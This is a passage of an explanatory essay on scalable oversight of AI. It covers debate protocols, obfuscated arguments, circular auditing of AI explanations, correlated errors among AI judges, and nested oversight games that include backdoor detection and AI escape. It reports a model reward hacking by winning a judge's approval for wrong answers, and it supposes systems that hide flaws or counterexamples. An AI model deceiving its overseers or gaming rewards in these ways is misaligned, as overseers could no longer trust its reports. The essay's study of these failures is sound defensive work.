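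A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument has this suspicious structure. The reply was that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will not, but a layperson cannot check that intuition.

### Which arguments can still be trusted

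Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a debate only when a random search would probably find a flaw. This may be because the argument is small enough to search thoroughly, or because its conclusion can be false only if many steps are wrong. For example, if at least 10% of the steps must be faulty for the conclusion to be false, 30 random checks would find a faulty step about 96% of the time if the conclusion is false.

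This is much weaker than the earlier theoretical result, in which unlimited debaters with cross-examination could handle NEXP. With debaters limited to efficient computation, Barnes and Christiano expect to reach only *MA*, a class of problems whose solutions come with proofs short enough to write out and check quickly, using some randomness. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments this small or robust.

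They think amplification has the same difficulty. According to the discussion under their post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions the model does not know how to answer. Suppose a person asks the model whether a large number has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. The model answers "no" every time and is right about nearly all of them, so the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. This tree looks much like one with a good decomposition and a correct answer, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree. Although amplification has no dishonest opponent, a poor choice of subquestions can do the same damage.

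### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 *doubly-efficient debate* protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by giving up recursion. One AI system has to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, so an honest opponent can go through it and find the error. A debater who denied that RSA-2048 had factors could no longer just claim that there are none below X, because the argument would have to include the work of ruling them out.

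The drawback is that the argument can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem quickly, while an argument that humans can check is as long as all the text the system was trained on. For a large change to a program, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

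Explaining only the disputed step would greatly shorten the explanation. Suppose a system reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, each taking 1,000 human-checkable steps to explain. The full explanation has a million steps. If the system writes out its own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one its opponent disputes, it writes 2,000. But then the system can again give answers that neither side knows how to check, and the opponent does not know which one to dispute.

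The same post considers a way to catch such bluffs. The opponent multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the system about the product's factors. If the copy claims there are none, the opponent reveals them. The method works only if the opponent can make problems that look like the disputed one and whose solutions it knows, but for some puzzles built on cryptographic functions, it is hard to produce even one solved example. The copy could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers had no workable way to show that this counted against its answer to the original question.

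### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require the opponent to find the error. One AI system, the *prover*, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the root question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer. The prover earns a small reward if this matches its own.
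2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator goes through the subclaims in order. For each one, it gives the probability that it is true, given the outcomes drawn for the previous ones, and a random draw then marks it true or false.
4. A program works out whether the current claim holds under these outcomes. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
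5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players return to instruction 2. At a leaf, a human verdict takes the place of the program's result, and the debate ends.

With *d* levels of splitting, the rounds count down from *d* to 0. In round *k*, the prover's reward is

*r^k* × *s* × (*m* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover's verdict *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number *r* is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. The first reward, for matching the provisional answer, is *r*^(*d*+1). The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

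Suppose the prover claims that the earlier number with a hidden factor is prime and divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator can detect that the claim is false, so it gives the root a probability of 0. It gives the first range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and adjusts the later probabilities so that exactly one range always comes out as containing a factor. The root then always comes out false, consistent with the estimate of 0.

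If the prover picks the first range and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 with a probability of 99.9% and loses 0.999 with a probability of 0.1%, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" does no better. To gain on average, the prover would have to know something about where the factor is. The estimator has therefore defended itself with the same vague statement that was useless to the honest party in an ordinary debate.

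### What the two guarantees say

The first guarantee is *completeness*, which means that an honest prover does well against any estimator, however powerful. It holds if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its decomposition is *ρ-stable*, meaning that errors grow by a factor of at most ρ from the subclaims to their parent. On such questions, the prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

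The second guarantee is *soundness*. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* can be as small as we like if the estimator does more computation. A prover that lies on 20% of questions therefore gets at most about 80% of the honest reward. This does not depend on stability or on whether anyone can answer the subclaims, so an obfuscated argument does not help.

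The estimator's size is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / *η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims per split and *n* is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that assigns every outcome the same probability. They adjust its estimates whenever a test based on the prover's own behavior can distinguish them from the true answers, and they show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. Nobody could run the procedure in practice, because it uses the true answers at every stage. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

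### A stable and an unstable decomposition

Suppose the software company supports the claim "the migration worked" with three tests, all of which would pass. In the first design, each test compares the whole database before and after the migration, and the claim counts as true if at least two tests pass. In the second, each test covers a different third of the tables, so all three have to pass.

A dishonest estimator says that each test has only a 90% chance of passing. In the second design, it can arrange the failures so that they never coincide. At least one test then fails 30% of the time, so a 10% error on each subclaim becomes a 30% error on the claim. In the first design, single failures are harmless. At worst, the estimator can make each of the three pairs of tests fail together 5% of the time, which makes the claim false 15% of the time.

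So ρ is 1.5 for the first design and 3 for the second. With 99 tests, ρ would be 1.98 if a majority were enough and 99 if all of them had to pass.

Now let the parties debate this claim with one level of splitting and *r* = 2/3. If the estimator is honest, the prover earns (2/3)² ≈ 0.444 for the first match and nothing afterwards. If the estimator lies as above, the prover says "too low" each time and picks the first test for the human to judge:

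| Prover's average reward | Two of three tests must pass | All three must pass |
|---|---|---|
| First match | 0.444 × 85% = 0.378 | 0.444 × 70% = 0.311 |
| Consistency of the estimates | 0 | 0 |
| Human verdict on the first test | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Total | 0.478 | 0.411 |

In the stable design, the lie raises the prover's reward above 0.444, so the estimator loses more by lying than it gains. In the unstable design, the estimator benefits from lying because the prover can expose only the small error on one test, even though the error on the root is large.

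Setting *r* to 1/3 would make the lie unprofitable in the second design too, but the honest prover's reward would fall to 0.111. The low reward becomes a much bigger problem with depth *d*, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^*d*. For ten levels, ρ^*d* is about 58 when ρ = 1.5 and 59,049 when ρ = 3. The second figure is also the number of leaves in a tree with three-way splits, so a decomposition that needs every subclaim to be true saves nothing over searching the tree at random.

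### The error in the first version

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. That definition limited how far the estimator's *conditional* probabilities could be from the truth, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the outcomes of the subclaims before it. The corrected definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall, or *marginal*, probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the preprint's original authors, found and fixed the error.

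The two definitions give different results for the company's first design. If each test has at most a 10% chance of failing whatever happened to the other tests, the chance that two or more fail is at most 2.8%, so the error seems to shrink on the way up the tree. But the old definition missed the possibility that an estimator could let the failures coincide while keeping each test's overall failure rate at 10%, which produces the 15% above.

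Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describes the earlier version. In its example of a stable argument, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

The protocol rejects an honest prover's argument if the prover has only unstable ways to split the question, even if it knows the right answer and can defend every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false conclusions that rest on unstable decompositions. They also consider stability a reasonable demand when people's judgments are imprecise. For example, researchers who combine many scientific studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and a result that depends on a single study deserves suspicion.

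A mathematical proof usually needs all its steps, so this requirement excludes many good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

Outside mathematics, stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, as when a conclusion rests on the majority of tests. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. If all three comparisons of the database use the same faulty program, they will miss the same records. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if evidence is independent, and how often real questions have enough independent evidence.

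Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscation is. For her, the problem had always been separating good long arguments from bad ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve her original examples. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her assessment. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

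Barnes was also hopeful because obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, and a new protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. The debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar systems with access to the same shortcuts, and that the guarantee would not hold against a much stronger prover. Charlie Steiner objected that human judges may have systematic biases, such as doubting any claim that sounds negative. Irving acknowledged that this could make the answers wrong even if someone checked the whole tree, in which case searching it faster would not help. He was particularly worried about AI systems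 that do safety research, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

In prover-estimator debate, the winning estimator depends on the prover's strategy, and the guarantee holds only on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* instead presents a protocol that makes honesty the best strategy for both players on each individual question. The paper also proves that any protocol that uses only human verdicts, and nothing about how people reach them, needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to have a fixed chance of finding the flawed subclaim.

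### Experiments with trained debaters

Some experiments suggest that debate improves answers in general. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, using another model's verdicts as the reward. When they trained a single model, its reward kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and fell, because the model had learned to get the judge's approval for wrong answers. Training with debate reduced this problem.

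*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. Debate helped on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the weaker model acting as judge was capable enough.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger AI models judged the leaves. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Training barely changed the prover, whose subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve reliably.

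Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, rather than to scale alone. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they used small models, shallow trees and noisy verdicts. They also trained the estimator to match the AI judges' labels, whereas in the protocol it tries to minimize the prover's reward. They don't consider their results a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test its central claim, because they built no arguments with hidden flaws. They recommend that test only once the training works.

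## Who can audit high-level nodes that experts cannot judge unaided?

Near the root of a large tree, even a local check can be too hard for an expert. The answers there summarize other summaries, often using terms that the AI system introduced lower in the tree, and whether the answers are sufficient depends on what those terms cover.

Suppose an AI system has rewritten a bank's payment software. A high node in its safety argument reads "no payment can be lost when a server fails", and it has two children:

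- Every payment is anchored before it leaves the customer's account.
- Anchored payments survive a handover.

An experienced database engineer doesn't know what "anchored" and "handover" mean here, because the system coined both terms while writing the code. The engineer can still see one possible gap. The second child covers a single handover, and a failing server might cause two in a row. Checking this would mean reading thousands of lines of code, so the engineer asks the system, which replies that a failure never causes more than one handover. The step looks valid with this premise added, so the engineer passes it.

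### When one fault corrupts both the answer and the help

The engineer's verdict now depends on a claim by the system under audit. If the system's argument left out power cuts that hit two servers, its explanation of the argument will probably leave them out too.

The audit is circular. It is meant to test whether the system's claims about the software are reliable, but the engineer has a reason to accept the explanation only if those claims are reliable. A pass is therefore evidence of reliability only for someone who already assumes the system is reliable.

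Relying on an AI system for help is not always circular. If the system points to the line of code that blocks a second handover, an engineer who can read that line can rely on the code instead of trusting the system. Help that nobody can check may also be useful, as long as its errors don't have the same cause as errors in the answers.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 10% of the steps at this level are invalid. The engineer passes every valid step and catches every invalid one unless the help is misleading. If *m* is the share of invalid steps that come with misleading help, then

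P(invalid | pass) = 0.1*m* / (0.9 + 0.1*m*)

| Invalid steps that come with misleading help (*m*) | Invalid steps among those passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the system's explanations mislead people 10% of the time, whether or not the step is valid, the audit removes most of the bad steps. But if the same blind spot produces both the bad step and the bad explanation, explanations of bad steps mislead people close to 100% of the time, and the steps that pass are hardly better than those that entered the audit.

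### A fuel gauge with a perfect record

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considered how anyone could justify the claim that a source of belief, such as sense perception, is reliable when the evidence usually comes from that same source. An argument from such evidence does not include its conclusion among its premises, but nobody could accept the premises without already relying on the source. Alston was still mostly optimistic that such claims could be justified.

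A well-known example by Jonathan Vogel weakens the case for optimism. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has never found out whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After ten days, the gauge has a perfect record, so she concludes that it is reliable. It is reliable, but she would have compiled the same record with a broken gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this kind of investigation "no-lose" because it can support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable but never undermine it.

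Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem. Kallestrup (2012) explains in *Bootstrap and rollback* that Cohen and Vogel both target the view that a reliable process can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. If that view is right, people could use that knowledge to establish that the process is reliable, which seems too easy. Kallestrup argues that recent attempts to accept this result fail.

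The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution to the problem of circularity, but it distinguishes people who doubt a source from people who merely don't know whether it is reliable. A circular argument cannot remove a doubt, and the hard cases are those in which nobody has any doubt to begin with. Companies commission audits because the system's reliability is in question, so auditors can set the hard cases aside, but they need a procedure whose result could count against the system.

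Comparing a system's answer with its own explanation is slightly better than Roxanne's procedure, because it can reveal a contradiction between them. But if they agree, the auditor learns only that the system is consistent.

### A compiler that hides its own flaw

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a fault that also corrupts the means of finding it. The fault is in a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into code a machine can run. An attacker proceeds as follows:

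1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that lets users log in.
2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. Compile this version, then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, so an auditor who reads it finds nothing. If the auditor recompiles it to be safe, the corrupted compiler puts both changes back.

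David A. Wheeler's method for catching this, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler with an independent origin. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with it. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though it will not match it bit for bit because different compilers translate code differently. The auditor then uses this result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always translates the same code the same way, the second result is identical to it. A hidden password trick would show up as a difference.

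The independent compiler can be slow or produce inefficient code, as long as it translates this one program correctly and does not contain the same trick. A match shows only that the suspect program corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read.

An auditor could similarly ask an independent AI assistant what "handover" means in the payment software. But two correct explanations in prose rarely match word for word, so someone has to judge whether they agree. It is also hard to know whether two AI models are independent.

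### From book summaries to critiques of critiques

In the book-summarizing project by Wu and colleagues, labelers judged each higher-level summary against lower-level summaries, which the model also wrote. If the model left an important event out of the lower-level summaries, the event was missing from both the summary being judged and the text labelers checked it against.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. These critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted. Readers could check each critique against the original text, so they did not have to trust the model. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not mention.

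In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), non-experts answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The researchers could measure this because they had an answer key, which an auditor near the root does not have.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether it is easier to judge a critique than to write one, and easier still to judge a critique of a critique. When people did all the work, their accuracy on school mathematics was 66% answering alone, 83% comparing two answers and 91% comparing two critiques. A majority vote among five people who answered alone took about as much effort as comparing two critiques and reached 82%.

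Wen and colleagues then gave people answers and critiques by a model, Qwen2.5-72B, that was better than they were at the task:

| What the person read | Mathematics: person | Mathematics: model | English: person | English: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 44% | 63% | 34% | 66% |
| Two of the model's answers | 69% | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Also two critiques of those answers | 70% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
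| Also two critiques of those critiques | 66% | – | 72% | – |

(The model columns give its accuracy with the same material.)

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The later differences are small. Each score covers 64 questions, so four percentage points is only two or three questions.

The experiment also left out the most dangerous case, in which all of the model's help comes from a consistent mistake, because Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. In their tests without people, when a critic model received two wrong answers, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B did so 1.1% of the time. Both are small, older models, but their results illustrate how help from the same source can repeat an error instead of exposing it.

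### Assistants that make the same mistakes

An auditor can get help from a different developer's model. This works like Wheeler's second compiler only if the two models make different mistakes, and several studies have found a large overlap in the mistakes models make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are beyond what their accuracy would lead us to expect. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

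(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Models also tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and higher scores remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

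*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was larger for more accurate models.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, this correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time.

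A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The three judges are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than two. (The formula describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right.)

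*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result on a task close to a local check, judging whether one short text follows from another or how the two are related. The votes of nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

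Adding weaker models to a panel can make its opinions more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models above. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better. Weak models may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for outvoting strong models.

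Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Such answers are hard to find near the root. An organization could plant faults there so that it knows the right verdict, but planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, as the tests of math solutions showed. It also cannot assume that results from easier nodes carry over, since the poor agreement between proof auditors suggests that the overlap in errors varies with the task.

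### Auditing from the leaves upward

The engineer can avoid the circle by starting at the bottom of the tree. A leaf might be the claim that the software writes each payment to two disks before it replies, which the engineer can confirm by reading a short function. The engineer then defines "anchored" in familiar terms and uses this written definition one level up. At each level, the engineer relies only on definitions and answers that have already passed.

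This can take much less work than verifying the subtree, because the engineer has to understand the children's answers but not confirm them. The engineer can skip leaves unrelated to the unfamiliar terms. In the earlier tree with three-way splits, however, each node just below the root has 120 items beneath it, and many of them may be relevant. Definitions also lose detail as they move up the tree. If "written to two disks" omits that both disks share a power supply, the engineer may have to go back down the tree to judge a claim about power cuts.

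The engineer should trust the answers that passed but not the system that gave them, because a system that explains single functions correctly may still be wrong about how hundreds of them interact.

Some proposals do extend trust to the system. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats each stage as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Adding stages narrows the capability gap at each one but gives the process more chances to fail.

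Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four such games, then calculated how well nested oversight would work with the best number of stages. They assumed a total gap of 400 points on a rating scale based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, which means people would choose the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

| Game | The overseer has to | Predicted success |
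|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. More stages helped in games where greater capability benefited the overseer more than its opponent. A single stage tended to be best in games where the opponent had the advantage at equal capability.

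These predictions come from simple games and old models, so we can infer little from them about the success rate of a real oversight scheme. The calculation also assumes the stages are independent, but Engels and colleagues note that errors in real stages may depend on each other. For example, if a model passes on a blind spot to the model it helps to train, later stages will not catch it.

### Evidence that needs no trust

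The engineer could ask an AI system to produce a case in which a failure causes two handovers, instead of asking whether one can. If the system proposes cutting the power to servers 3 and 7 within the same second, the engineer can try this on a test copy of the software. If a payment disappears, the engineer knows that "no payment can be lost" is false, regardless of why the system proposed the test or what it overlooked.

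Mathematicians have used AI systems this way. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving rules that turn a string of bits into a single bit. Each rule is scored by how well the remaining bits predict the output after each input bit is erased with probability *p*. Mathematicians had asked whether majority vote scores best among rules that give both outputs equally often. GPT-5 Pro suggested a five-bit rule that scores higher when *p* is 0.40. Each bit can be 0, 1 or erased, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 strings to consider, and the mathematicians confirmed the result by hand without needing to know how the model had found the rule.

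Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one, as it is when a human auditor searches. The system may have missed the same case as the argument's author, or it may be hiding a counterexample it found.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A machine-checked proof can confirm a true answer without anyone having to trust its author. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every inference in a proof follows fixed rules. A person who trusts the kernel therefore does not have to sample the steps.

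In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. Many of them come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems.

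Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so that every division has a result. The claim "there is a number *x* for which 1/*x* = 0" is therefore provable in Lean, with *x* = 0, though most mathematicians would call it false. Lean's kernel is correct to accept the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the one in the manuscript.

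The person also has to read the definitions behind the statement and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions or leave a placeholder where an argument should be. For example, OpenAI earlier claimed that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a fluid can start in a regular state and develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. Mathematicians have to confirm that the formal definitions of "regular" and "singularity" match those in the original problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents took about 88 hours to find the result, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

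If an expert cannot understand the definitions and asks the AI system to explain them, the audit becomes circular again. The expert can avoid this by requesting Lean proofs of simple statements that should follow from a definition, such as that a fluid at rest counts as regular. If the definition is wrong, one of these statements may be false.

An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI helped OpenAI with the October release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as "confirmed" by this group, but Mediafax reports that the group said its participation does not validate them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. A Lean proof can show that a theorem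 is true, but it cannot supply that information or show how a model arrived at the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims of a single agent solving a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can replicate them.

For the payment software, engineers could formally prove that a program never discards an anchored payment. But someone would have to decide what "safe" includes before they could prove "this software is safe", and the kernel would accept a definition that left out security.

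### How far people can vouch for an automated verifier

Where no formal proof is available, people can test an AI verifier on a sample and then rely on it for the rest. In December 2025, Cao and colleagues did this with four models' attempts to prove 253 exercises from a textbook on randomized algorithms. An AI model had typed up the exercises, and a researcher first checked each one against the original and corrected mistakes such as invented variables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then marked every proof 1 or 0, and people reviewed a random 20% of these verdicts. If the verifier's results diverged from theirs by at most 20%, they accepted its verdicts on the whole set. Otherwise, they would run the evaluation again.

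This test can rule out a very poor verifier, but it allows a lot of error. Suppose people review 200 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct proofs and 40 of the flawed ones. It disagrees with the reviewers on 40 of the 200 proofs, exactly 20%, so it passes. But 40 of the 140 proofs it accepted, or 29%, are flawed, and it accepted 70% of the proofs when only half are correct. If at least 80% of the proofs were correct, a verifier that accepted everything would also pass.

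The rule does not specify whether "diverge" refers to individual verdicts or overall scores. If it means overall scores, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a verifier that wrongly accepted 50 proofs and wrongly rejected 50 would show no divergence. Cao and colleagues' main text gives the threshold but not the divergence they measured.

A limit of 20% is also too loose to support close comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models tested, and it came first by its own verdicts with 66.4%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 62.1%. Goel and colleagues' results give reason to suspect that a verifier will favor its own proofs, but they do not show that this happened here.

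Reporting the two kinds of error separately would be more informative. For an audit, the share of accepted items that are wrong usually matters more. If people recheck 300 randomly chosen accepted items and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that this share is below 1%.

That conclusion applies only to items like those in the sample, and only if the reviewers can judge them. Reviewers should also reach their own verdicts before they see the verifier's. Graduate-level reviewers can do this for textbook exercises. In a tree like the one for the payment software, they can do it for the function that writes to two disks, but a random sample will also include nodes they can't judge unaided, like "no payment can be lost when a server fails". If they ask the verifier to explain those nodes, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is right. If they leave those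 nodes out, they test the verifier only on nodes they can judge without it.
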